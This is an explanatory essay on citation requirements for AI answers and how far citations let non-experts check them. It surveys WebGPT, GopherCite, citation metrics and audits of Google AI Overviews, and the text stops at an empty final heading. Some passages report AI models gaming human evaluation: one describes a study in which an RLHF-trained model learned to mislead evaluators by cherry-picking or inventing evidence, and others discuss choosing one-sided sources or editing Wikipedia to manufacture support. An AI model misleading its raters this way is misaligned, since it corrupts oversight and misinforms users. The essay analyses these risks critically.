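# Requiring AI answers to cite sources so that non-experts can check them

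## What it means to require citations, and whom it is meant to help

A citation requirement for AI answers is a rule that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, must give a link, reference or quotation as evidence for its factual statements. OpenAI and DeepMind trained models to do this in 2021 and 2022, and Google now puts links beside the AI-written summaries at the top of many of its search pages. Part of the case for the requirement is the hope that non-experts who cannot tell whether an answer is right can still tell whether a cited page supports it.

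### One answer, without and with a link

In September 2026, researchers at Northwestern University sent about 3,600 health questions to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the generated summaries with links that Google shows above some search results. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the overview's sources contained such an instruction.

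Without its links, the advice sounds sensible, but to judge it the parent would have to know how doctors manage minor head injuries, or search and decide alone which results to believe. In *WebGPT*, which describes an OpenAI model trained to browse the web and collect references, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) similarly say that without references, the people they paid to judge answers would often have needed expertise, even with a search engine.

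If the advice linked to *Head injury and concussion*, a page from Britain's National Health Service, the parent could check the claim without medical knowledge. (This link is an illustration; the overview's own links may have gone elsewhere.) The page's advice on home care contradicts the claim, saying "you or your child do not need to stay awake if you're tired". *Advice following Emergency Department attendance*, a leaflet from Alder Hey children's hospital, also says that normal naps and sleep are fine, and adds that a child who sleeps longer than usual should be easy to wake.

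The parent started out asking whether the claim was true and ended up asking whether it was on the page. According to Nakano and colleagues, the second question is much easier to answer. They also found it easier to write an unambiguous procedure for answering it, so two people checking the same answer agree more often.

### Why this matters for training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to raise its predicted rating. The accuracy of an answer affects this training only through the judgement of the raters, who are paid to assess the answers. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that is merely plausible, they will reward both, and the training will push the model towards whatever sounds right.

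In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), each with two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them. The evaluators could read the passage, had three minutes to decide, and received double pay for a correct decision. After the model was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model built from ordinary users' preferences, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, while its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after.

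The model was small (7 billion parameters) and three minutes is very little time for a text of that length, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models or to patient raters. Evaluators' comments showed that the model persuaded people by picking out convenient evidence from the passage or making evidence up. The evaluators were misled even though they had the source, because they had to find the right place in a long text themselves. A citation that points to the exact sentence spares readers that search. For this reason, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) chose short verbatim quotations over links to whole pages when they built GopherCite, DeepMind's citing model, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*.

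### Claim, citation and support

A claim is one factual statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. A sentence can contain several claims. For example, "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two. A citation is a link, reference or quotation attached to a claim as evidence for it.

Support is harder to define. A cited page supports a claim if someone who read the page would agree that the claim is there, whether or not the page is right. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formal definition, in which a cited passage P supports a statement s if a "generic hearer", an ordinary person with no special knowledge, would affirm "According to P, s".

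A passage can support a claim that requires a small inference. If the passage gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age. The claim also has to make sense on its own. A checker can't judge "He was 25 years old" without using the conversation to work out who "he" is and what time the claim refers to.

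Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their measure and assess the quality of the source separately. Menick and colleagues, however, told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, so their ratings depend slightly on what the raters already know.

### Two measures and a worked example

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses two percentages to measure how well citations support an answer, and most later audits use them in some form.

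Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited sources fully support. Every statement about the outside world counts, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. The system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user do not count.

Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports the whole statement always counts. One that supports only part of it counts only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Counting these partial citations avoids penalizing a system for combining two sources that each hold half of the evidence.

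Here is an invented answer to the parent's question, with four sentences and five citations to four invented pages, A to D.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cold pack brings down the swelling, and paracetamol eases a headache. | A: cold packs only. B: paracetamol only. | Yes, by A and B together | 2 of 2 |
| An adult should stay for 24 hours and get help if the child vomits. | A: both points. C: vomiting only. | Yes, by A alone | 1 of 2 |
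| The child should stay awake. | D: nothing about sleep. | No | 0 of 1 |
| Most bumps on the head are not serious. | No citation | No | None to count |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%. Precision is (1 + 2) / 5, or 60%. Page C doesn't count toward precision because page A already fully supports the statement. Liu and colleagues also take the harmonic mean of the two figures, which is about 55% here.

Either number can be high while the other is low. Deleting the links to C and D would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 50%, and the parent would still have to take two sentences on trust. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would greatly raise recall but make precision very low.

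The score does not depend on whether a sentence is true. The last sentence in the table is correct (the NHS page opens with much the same words), but it counts as a failure because no cited source supports it. If page D had been an old website that told parents to keep children awake, the bad advice would have counted as a success.

Comparisons between audits also depend on what each audit counts. Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences, while Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split answers into single claims. If one clause in a sentence is unsupported, the whole sentence fails under the first method, but only that claim fails under the second.

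### The systems that cite

Attributed question answering is the simplest case, and mostly a research task. The system answers a question and points to a passage that supports the answer. In an example from *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), someone asks for the order of the Netflix Marvel shows, and the system returns a list of six titles and one Wikipedia paragraph. Raters then judge whether they can understand the response and whether the passage fully supports it. The system's score is the share of test questions on which most raters say yes to both. Without the passage, raters would have to find evidence themselves, or the researchers would need to list every acceptable answer in advance.

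A generative search engine writes an answer from web pages and links to them. People chose to use the ones that Liu and colleagues audited in 2023, which included Bing Chat and perplexity.ai, but Google's AI Overviews reach people who only meant to search. A version of Gemini writes the overviews, working with Google's ordinary ranking system, and Agnoli and colleagues put their monthly users at 2.5 billion. Whether an overview appears depends heavily on the wording of the search. In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues got one for 64.7% of trending searches phrased as questions and for 9.5% of the rest. In the Northwestern health sample, nearly every question produced one. Those overviews averaged 283 words, which takes about a minute to read, but the ones with any sources cited 8.5 on average, which is a lot of pages for a reader to open.

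Deep research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations; OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all sell one. The link between a sentence and its source can be indirect. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, one component plans the report, several others each write a one-page research note with its own numbered references, and a writing component produces the report from the plan, the notes and a master list of web addresses. The writing component may therefore be paraphrasing a note about a page rather than the page itself. If the note gets a date wrong, the report can repeat the error while linking to the correct page.

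Systems also differ in when they add citations. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes models that produce references from memory, models that retrieve pages and then write from them, and models that write first and look for sources afterwards. When a model writes first, its answer does not come from the cited page. A reader can still check whether the page supports the claim, but a citation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Menick and colleagues say that their method makes no attempt to guarantee a connection between the two.

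### The rater and the ordinary user

GopherCite's designers wanted its quotations to help "the user or data rater", who are very different readers. A developer can tell a rater to open the source, pay the rater for the time, test the rater's judgement and stop employing those who do badly. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues kept only contractors who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons. An ordinary user is neither instructed nor paid to check, and wants to get on with whatever prompted the question.

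The two kinds of checking also help different people. A user's check helps that user, while a rater's check can change the model or a published score, so it may help people who never click on a citation. But the same citations that make raters more accurate may make users who don't check them more gullible. Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative partly because of their references, which could lead to over-reliance, meaning that people accept a wrong answer because the system gave it.

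### Five conditions for a check to work

For a citation to let a non-expert catch a bad answer, and rely on a good one, five things have to hold.

1. The page opens. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an evaluation of machine-written investment research, describes a report with the correct price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, $35 billion, and a dead link behind it. The evaluators found no trace of the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that it had never existed. (The archive does not hold everything, so this is strong evidence and not quite proof.) Such a fabricated link differs from one to a page that has since moved or closed.

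2. The page supports the claim. Another report in that evaluation gave February 2024 as the month in which Britain's competition regulator closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace. The cited government page gives 3 November. The link works and the page is about the right case, so a glance would pass it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scores working links, relevant pages and matching facts separately for this reason, and across 14 models the facts came out worst.

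3. The reader looks. A developer can make this happen for a rater. For a user it is a matter of choice, and a perfect citation that nobody opens checks nothing.

4. The reader judges support correctly. The word "awake" occurs twice on the NHS page. A hurried parent who searched for it would land first on "cannot stay awake", in the list of reasons to call an ambulance, and could easily take that as confirmation that the child must not sleep.

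5. The page is itself reliable. Asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, an answer that Nakano and colleagues put down to its habit of sometimes quoting unreliable sources. A reader who checked such an answer against its source could find perfect support for it.

No benchmark covers the whole list. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found none that covers even the machine's part in full, which runs from the claim through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source, and does not include the reader.

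## The argument for requiring citations, and where it can fail

Most of what people believe about medicine or physics rests on evidence that other people have. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a layperson usually has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, such as her training and her standing among colleagues, and he may not understand her reasons for the claim at all. The chain can run through several people, but Hardwig argues that it must end with someone who has the evidence.

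When a model answers without sources, the reader can't follow the chain of sources behind a claim, which could come from a cardiology textbook or from a joke on a forum. A citation names the next source in that chain, so the reader can rely on, for example, the National Health Service instead of the model. The reader still doesn't have the evidence. Hardwig points out that most scholarly footnotes are also appeals to authority.

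To justify a rule that models must cite, the argument needs four premises:

1. Judging whether a page supports a claim takes less expertise than judging whether the claim is true.
2. Wrong claims tend to lack a supporting page.
3. Readers or raters will look.
4. Answers improve when someone may check them.

All four hold in easy cases, and each has hard ones.

### Judging support instead of truth

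In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, whose truth only people in the field can assess, and exoteric ones, which outsiders can also check. Whether a child may sleep after a bump on the head is an esoteric question for most parents, but they can check whether an NHS page allows it. Citations are attractive because they give non-experts an exoteric claim like this to check.

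The appeal of requiring citations depends on whether non-experts can understand the sources. In a footnote, Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements in words that a novice understands, though he can't tell whether they are true, from those in vocabulary he never learned. A citation helps him very little with the second kind. Hardwig gives an example of each. He could follow a study of how mass media affect voters, though not assess its merits, but he could not even read the papers behind relativity. If an answer linked to both, he could confirm that it had reported the media study correctly, but he could only compare its symbols with those in the relativity paper.

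Technical abstracts cause more trouble when they look readable. Hardwig reprints the first page of a 1983 particle-physics paper. In the abstract, the physicists report 47 "charm events" (sightings of a certain short-lived kind of particle). They add that 37 of these survived "all the necessary cuts", and that they used "this number" to calculate the charm cross section (roughly, how readily the particles form). Suppose an AI answer claims that they based the calculation on 47 events. A layperson who opens the abstract finds 47 in the first sentence and the calculation two sentences later, and accepts the claim. A physicist would reject it, knowing that a cut is a rule for discarding doubtful events and that "this number" is therefore 37.

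People can misread medical abstracts in a similar way. For example, an AI answer might claim that a drug does not work and cite an abstract that reports "no statistically significant difference" between the drug and a placebo in 40 patients. The abstract supports only the weaker claim that this trial did not detect an effect, because a trial of 40 patients can easily miss a real one. To most people, the two claims sound the same.

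These cases are a problem for the usual definition of support, which rests on an ordinary reader's judgement. An ordinary reader would say that both citations support their claims and a specialist would disagree, so an audit that relied on lay raters would count both as good.

Goldman also says that novices are badly placed to judge whether evidence supports a conclusion. He means whether data support a theory, which a citation checker doesn't normally have to judge. The checker only has to find the conclusion on the cited page if the page states it outright, but faces the same difficulty as Goldman's novice if the model drew the conclusion from data on the page. So the premise is sound for claims that a source states plainly, and it gets weaker as the model infers more.

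### Errors that have a source

If a model invents a date or a dose, it probably won't find a source that supports it, because there are many possible wrong answers and someone is unlikely to have published the same one. But a model can usually find a page to cite for an error it picked up from the web, such as old medical advice, an advertising claim or a popular myth.

It can often find several, which looks better than it is. Goldman shows why with Bayes's rule, under which evidence shifts belief according to a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the facts that two pages both make it. The ratio for the pair is

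P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

Four links after a sentence do not show whether four people investigated the claim or only one did. Suppose an answer cites two pages, X and Y, for a claim, and that a page like X would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false (these numbers are invented). That ratio of 4 to 1 should move a reader who started at 50% confidence to 80%. If Y is just as good and its author worked independently, the ratio for the pair is 16 to 1, and the reader should reach 94%. If Y's author copied X and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, Y's ratio is 1 to 1, and the reader should stay at 80%. The same is true if Y's author would repeat X only 40% of the time, provided that percentage is the same for true and false claims.

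A genuine quotation can also mislead when its context is missing. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, DeepMind's GopherCite answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues reported this as one of the cases in which a supported claim was false. A reader who notices the novel's title will see the problem. A reader would be less likely to notice it if, to take an invented example, an AI quoted only "the vaccine causes infertility" from a sentence that began "Campaigners wrongly allege that".

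The converse of this premise, that true claims should have a supporting page, matters almost as much. Many true claims have no page that a reader could check quickly. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Nobody has had reason to write this down, and proving it from sources would mean checking the occupations of every president. As a hypothetical example, if 90 of 100 claims were right and 10 were wrong, and a tenth of the right ones and half of the wrong ones lacked support, a reader who checked them all would find 14 unsupported claims, 9 of them true. A missing source is a reason to look further, but with these numbers it would not justify concluding that the claim is false.

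### Whether anyone looks

Ordinary users, unlike raters, can choose not to check, and Hardwig's argument suggests that this is often reasonable. He argues that someone who insisted on assessing everything for himself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to people who know more, because no one has time to assess everything well.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one claim in ten is wrong, that the cited page fails to support half of the wrong claims, and that a reader who opens the page notices the mismatch 70% of the time. Each check then has a 3.5% chance of catching an error (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7), so the reader opens about 29 pages for every error caught. That is too much work to confirm the running time of a film, but it may well be worth it when a child has a head injury.

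Hardwig says that scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. Readers of AI answers probably decide what to check in a similar way. This is a sensible way to catch errors that look odd, but it can miss errors that look right. A parent who has always heard that a child must stay awake after a bump on the head will see nothing fishy in an answer that repeats it, and so has no reason to open the cited page that would correct the mistake.

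### Whether checks improve answers

Hardwig argues that bias or dishonesty matters less among scientists, because colleagues can test a scientist's arguments and will find him out. The threat of exposure influences people who have reputations to lose. For a language model, the possibility of a check makes a difference only if someone records the result and acts on it, for instance when a rater's score is added to the training data or a company changes its product after an embarrassing audit.

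When the marks do go into training, they push the model towards answers that pass the check. This should mostly help, since inventing a claim and then finding a page to support it is harder than reporting what a page contains. But a model can also pass by avoiding true statements that nobody has written down in a quotable form, or by choosing evidence from only one side, as the model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned to do with passages of text.

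One-sided evidence is hard to catch because every citation can be accurate. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model that drew only on the company-funded reports could support every sentence with an accurate quotation from a real page, and so score 100% on both citation recall and precision, while still giving patients a far too favourable view of the drugs.

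Goldman thinks that an expert's financial interests are among the easier things for a novice to discover, and an answer could make them easier still by naming who paid. In *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors score disclosure of such ties separately from whether the source supports the claim. Their example is an answer that recommends a product based on a paid affiliate's review. Under their scheme, an answer has a material omission if the source has a relevant tie, the answer adopts the source's claim, the tie affects how a reader should take the claim, and the answer does not disclose the tie. If the auditor cannot settle one of these four conditions, the case stays unresolved, so failing to find a tie never counts as proof of independence, which seems right. So far Zhou and colleagues have run their checking program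 only on synthetic records with the judgements already filled in, so we don't yet know how often real answers omit such ties or whether auditors would agree about them.

Menick and colleagues suggest a more ambitious remedy, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim. Goldman gives some reason to think a novice could use the result. Even if he can't assess the arguments, he can notice that one side keeps answering objections while the other never manages to. Goldman calls this an inconclusive sign of expertise, because skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. The warning applies with some force to language models, since fluency is their greatest strength.

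### What a supported answer leaves out

Other critics object to the synthesized answer itself, with or without links. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022), a response to proposals from Google to turn search into a conversation with a language model, argues that people often search to learn what the options are, and that a single synthesized answer hides those options while sounding final.

In the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender describes calling a nurse advice line with a friend. After a long wait, they learned that the nurse could not help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan. A citation would not have prevented this. Pages for such lines invite "you" to call at any hour, and only the context shows that "you" means members of a particular plan. Such a page would have fully supported an answer that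 gave the number. A plain list of links would at least have included several insurers' names, which would have shown that the insurer matters.

Shah and Bender's other example is a person asking who can help them avoid eviction. The relevant pages belong to governments, charities and some predatory companies, and the person needs to see that range to tell them apart. A fluent paragraph with a link or two shows only what the system selected.

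Bender told MIT Technology Review (2022) that it is "infantilizing" to suppose that people get information by asking an expert who just hands it over. Hardwig would disagree, since he thinks deferring to an expert is often rational, provided the layperson has good reasons to regard the other party as an expert. That condition brings his view closer to Bender's than it first seems, because a confident paragraph from a model does not give a layperson such reasons, and a link to an unfamiliar website does not give many.

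Parts of *Situating Search* are out of date. Shah and Bender doubted that such a system's text would have any solid connection to the pages it linked to. Systems that retrieve pages and write from them do have one, though it is far from perfect. Current chatbots can also ask which medical plan the caller has. Lists of links have problems too, and the paper complains that search engines place misinformation beside credible sources. Its point about the range of sources readers see has held up better. A rule requiring citations makes systems show the pages they used, but readers still don't learn which pages were passed over.

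### How many errors a check can catch

The premises about catching errors can go into one small model. Let u be the share of wrong claims that their source fails to support, c the share of those cases in which the reader looks, and d the chance that a reader who looks notices the problem. Then

share of wrong claims caught = u × c × d.

The table applies this to 1,000 wrong claims. All the values are invented, with u = 0.5 and d = 0.7 throughout.

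| How often the reader looks | Unsupported claims looked at, of 500 | Errors caught, of 1,000 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 (c = 0.01) | 5 | 3.5 | 0.35% |
| 1 time in 10 (c = 0.10) | 50 | 35 | 3.5% |
| Every time (c = 1) | 500 | 350 | 35% |

The bottom row represents a rater whose job is to open every source. Given the same answers and links, this rater catches a hundred times as many errors as the user in the top row.

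Even that rater catches only 35% of the errors, which is u × d. Looking more often raises c, but c cannot go above 1. Opening more links would not catch the other 650 errors. For 500 of them, the cited page contains the wrong claim, so comparing the answer with the page shows no mismatch. For the remaining 150, the page doesn't support the claim, but the reader checks it and misses the problem. Slower reading or shorter quotations might raise d towards 1, and the limit would then be u, or 50%. A reader might still reject some of the supported errors because the page is satire or salesmanship, but that requires judging the source, which takes more of the knowledge he was supposed not to need.

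The value of u depends on the system, and it can change in a way that is easy to misread. If a developer trains a model until it writes only what its pages contain, the total number of errors should fall, perhaps by a lot. Every remaining error would then come from a page that contains it, so u would be zero and comparing claims with pages would catch nothing. Restricting the model to reliable sources would reduce these errors, since fewer of its pages would contain false claims.

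The model also leaves out any effect of citations on people who don't open them. With c = 0.10, checking catches 35 wrong claims in 1,000. If seeing links led readers to accept 40 other wrong claims that they would otherwise have doubted, the citations would do more harm than good.

### A few checkers for many readers

The best reply to these small numbers is that one reader who checks can be enough, if everyone sees the same text and that reader can correct it for the others. Suppose that 1,000 people read the same unsupported claim, that each checks the citation with probability 0.01, and that each who checks notices the problem with probability 0.7. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.993^1000, or 99.9%. Public encyclopedias fix errors in roughly this way. Chatbots usually write a new answer for each user, so finding an error in one conversation doesn't help other users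 unless the person who found it reports it and the company acts.

Auditors avoid this problem by sampling. If 10% of a system's claims are unsupported and an auditor checks 20 at random, the probability of finding at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, assuming the auditor never misses a mismatch. If the auditor has a 70% chance of noticing each mismatch, as in the table, the probability falls to 77%, which is still good for a check that takes an afternoon.

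Checking 20 claims is enough to show that a system makes unsupported claims, but it gives a poor estimate of how often. If 5% of a system's claims are unsupported, a sample of 20 will include at least one 64% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes that system from one with twice the rate. To estimate a 10% rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs to check about 860 claims. No user would do that, but a company or a university easily could. Rare and dangerous errors are harder to detect. If one claim in 1,000 is both unsupported and harmful, a sample of 20 will include one about 2% of the time.

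An audit gives the public something like a track record, which Goldman thinks may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only specialists could tell whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. An astronomer who keeps getting such dates right shows people that she knows something, even if they never learn her methods. Citation auditors don't have to wait, because they can compare a claim with the cited page today. But a good audit record shows only that an AI reports its sources faithfully, which is weaker evidence than a record of being right.

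Hardwig would add that a reader who trusts the audit is still not independent. He says that people who check one expert by asking others have only "extended and refined" their reliance. That is true here as well, but reliance on an auditor is unusually well founded. Checking a cardiologist takes another cardiologist, whereas any careful reader can follow the same links and repeat an audit of whether the sources support the answer, at least where the sources are in plain language. Auditors therefore have good reason to expect to be caught if they cheat.

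Auditors who don't know the subject face the same ceiling as other readers. With u at 0.5, half of the wrong claims would pass their audit even if they opened every page and never misread one. Finding those claims requires auditors who know the subject. The audit record also applies only to the version of the system that the auditors tested, and companies replace their models every few months.

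## Systems trained and tested to cite their sources

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were trained to cite their sources, which were shown to raters whose job was to read them. Both models are long out of date, but later work still finds the problems their designers reported.

### How WebGPT collected its references

OpenAI gave GPT-3, a language model that could not look anything up, a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a few notes on its progress, and it replied with a command. It could run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll, jump to a phrase on the page, or quote an extract. The program saved each quoted extract with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model stopped it or reached a limit on actions or on the total length of the quotations. The model then wrote its answer from the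 question and the saved extracts, so raters saw the same evidence that the model had when it wrote.

Nakano and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 recordings of people using this browser. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, which were shown with their references. They could record judgements on details, but only their overall verdicts of better, worse or equal were used to train a reward model to predict which answer raters would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

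Raters preferred that version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A new group of raters, who saw the answers without references, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Neither result shows that references made the ratings more accurate. OpenAI had a good argument for references but did not measure how much they contributed. Its main experiments compare training methods and model sizes, and none of them trains a model on ratings made without references.

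The references did not make every error visible. Nakano and colleagues found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications, and that WebGPT's remaining errors came mostly from paraphrasing or combining sources incorrectly. They also warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. They considered the possibility that a model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for itself, which WebGPT could not do because its browser could only search and follow existing links.

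### How DeepMind trained GopherCite

GopherCite sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search instead of operating a browser. It read the resulting pages and wrote a short answer followed by a page title and a quotation. While the model wrote the quotation, the program let it use only word sequences that appeared in the source. Without this restriction, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. The restriction prevented invented quotations, but the model could still choose quotations badly.

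Menick and colleagues trained it in a loop:

1. They showed Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, a few examples of answers with quotations, and it generated tens of thousands more. Raters picked out the good ones, which gave a first training set of about 5,000.
2. They trained Gopher to imitate the good examples, but only briefly, to teach it the format without changing much else.
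3. Raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported by its quotation. A smaller reward model learned to predict these judgements from about 33,000 pairs.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted Gopher to earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in step 2.
5. Raters judged the new model's answers, and the loop began again. The team went round four times for short factual questions and twice more for ELI5.

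The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so that it had the same information as a rater or user. Training therefore could not directly penalize a quotation that meant something different in context.

For each question, GopherCite generated up to 64 candidate answers from different search results and returned the one with the highest reward score. If that score fell below a chosen threshold, it could answer "I don't know" instead.

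Raters judged its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of Natural Questions, which are real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, and for 67% of a set of ELI5 questions. The Natural Questions dataset's own answers, paired with the Wikipedia paragraphs that annotators had chosen, scored 83.5%. Much of the system's performance came from choosing among candidates, since the model from step 2 scored only 50% on Natural Questions when raters saw its first attempt.

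These percentages come from small and rather favourable samples. The ELI5 set had 121 questions, all from threads where the top Reddit answer included a link, so they were probably easier than usual to answer from a source. For Natural Questions, Menick and colleagues started with 307 questions but reported on the 115 for which every system had a rated answer. Bohnet and colleagues objected that raters could skip items and that nobody had explained why they did. The 80% figure is too high if raters skipped the confusing items.

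Declining to answer some questions raised the percentages further. When GopherCite attempted only 70% of the questions, just over 90% of its answers were good on Natural Questions and just over 80% on ELI5. The table shows these results as approximate counts per 100 questions.

| Questions | Policy | Good answers | Bad answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answer everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
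| Natural Questions | Decline 30 | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5 | Answer everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5 | Decline 30 | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, declining to answer avoided 13 bad answers but lost 17 good ones. On the harder ELI5 questions, it avoided 19 bad answers and lost 11 good ones. Either tradeoff could suit a non-expert, who can try another source after an "I don't know" but may never notice a bad answer.

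### Supported answers that were false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters who saw the evidence judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but raters who compared the same answers with lists of correct and incorrect ones judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

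The earlier model of how many errors a check can catch used an invented value of 0.5 for u, the share of wrong claims that their source fails to support. This experiment gives an upper limit on the real value for one set of questions. Only 22.4% of the answers were truthful (informative or not), so at least 37% were both false and, according to raters, supported. That is nearly half of all the false answers, which means u was at most about 0.52. Ordinary questions contain fewer traps, so this limit may not apply to them.

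The raters' comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true but accepted them anyway. Menick and colleagues point to a deeper cause. Few people publish a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a model that must quote something can find plenty of support for the false answer but none for the true one. GopherCite did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because many articles debunk the 10% myth.

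WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA were true and informative 54% of the time. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to Bing's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources, whereas GopherCite received whatever pages Google returned. The two teams used different raters and procedures, so the difference in their results is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that better sources help with errors that readers cannot catch by comparing a claim with the cited page.

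### From human judgement to automatic scoring

Early teams each judged support by their own rules, which made their results hard to compare. Rashkin and colleagues turned their "According to P, s" definition into a shared test called Attributable to Identified Sources. Raters first check that a statement is understandable in context, then that the source supports all of it.

In trials on conversations, summaries and descriptions of tables, trained raters reached moderate to high agreement. Some cases remain hard. For example, a source might give running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*, and a system might say that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

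Bohnet and colleagues used the test in their Attributed Question Answering benchmark, with 1,000 Natural Questions and five raters for each answer. The best system found a supporting Wikipedia paragraph for 65.5% of the questions. The team also tried replacing the raters with a program that predicts whether one text follows from another. Across systems, the program's scores closely matched the raters' (a correlation of 0.96), but the match was much weaker on individual questions, so such a program is useful for ranking systems but unreliable for checking a single citation.

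*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that uses a similar program and needs no raters. It has 3,000 questions from three datasets, including 1,000 from ELI5. A system must cite passages of about 100 words to support its answers. The answers are lists of short items for one dataset and full sentences for the other two. ALCE measures citation recall and precision, the fluency of the text, and how much of a correct answer the text covers.

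The extra measures prevent systems from doing well on the test by copying text. A system that copies the first passage it finds and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores, but the result does not read like an answer. Copying only the passage's first two sentences leaves out too much of the answer.

These are some of the results on ASQA, the part of ALCE with ambiguous factual questions:

| System | Correct short answers included (%) | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
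|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, five passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| The same, best of four attempts | 40.2 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| ChatGPT, summaries of ten passages | 43.3 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4, five passages | 41.3 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4, twenty passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| ChatGPT, no passages, citations added later | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

GPT-4 was the stronger model, but with the same five passages its citation recall was lower than ChatGPT's. Giving ChatGPT summaries let it cover more of the answer, but its citations got worse. On ELI5, even the best systems' citations did not fully support about half of their output.

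The second row needs careful reading because the same program chose the best attempt and graded it. Bohnet and colleagues found that when a program picked the supporting passages, people rated the results lower than the program's general accuracy would predict. But for this row, Gao and colleagues report that human judges also saw an improvement.

ALCE became the standard test for work on citation. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counted nine later studies that reused it and found only one other benchmark that had been reused. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) is one of the papers that test on ALCE, and it relies on the same grading program. When researchers all optimize for one program's scores, some of the progress may be specific to that program.

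### What specialists found

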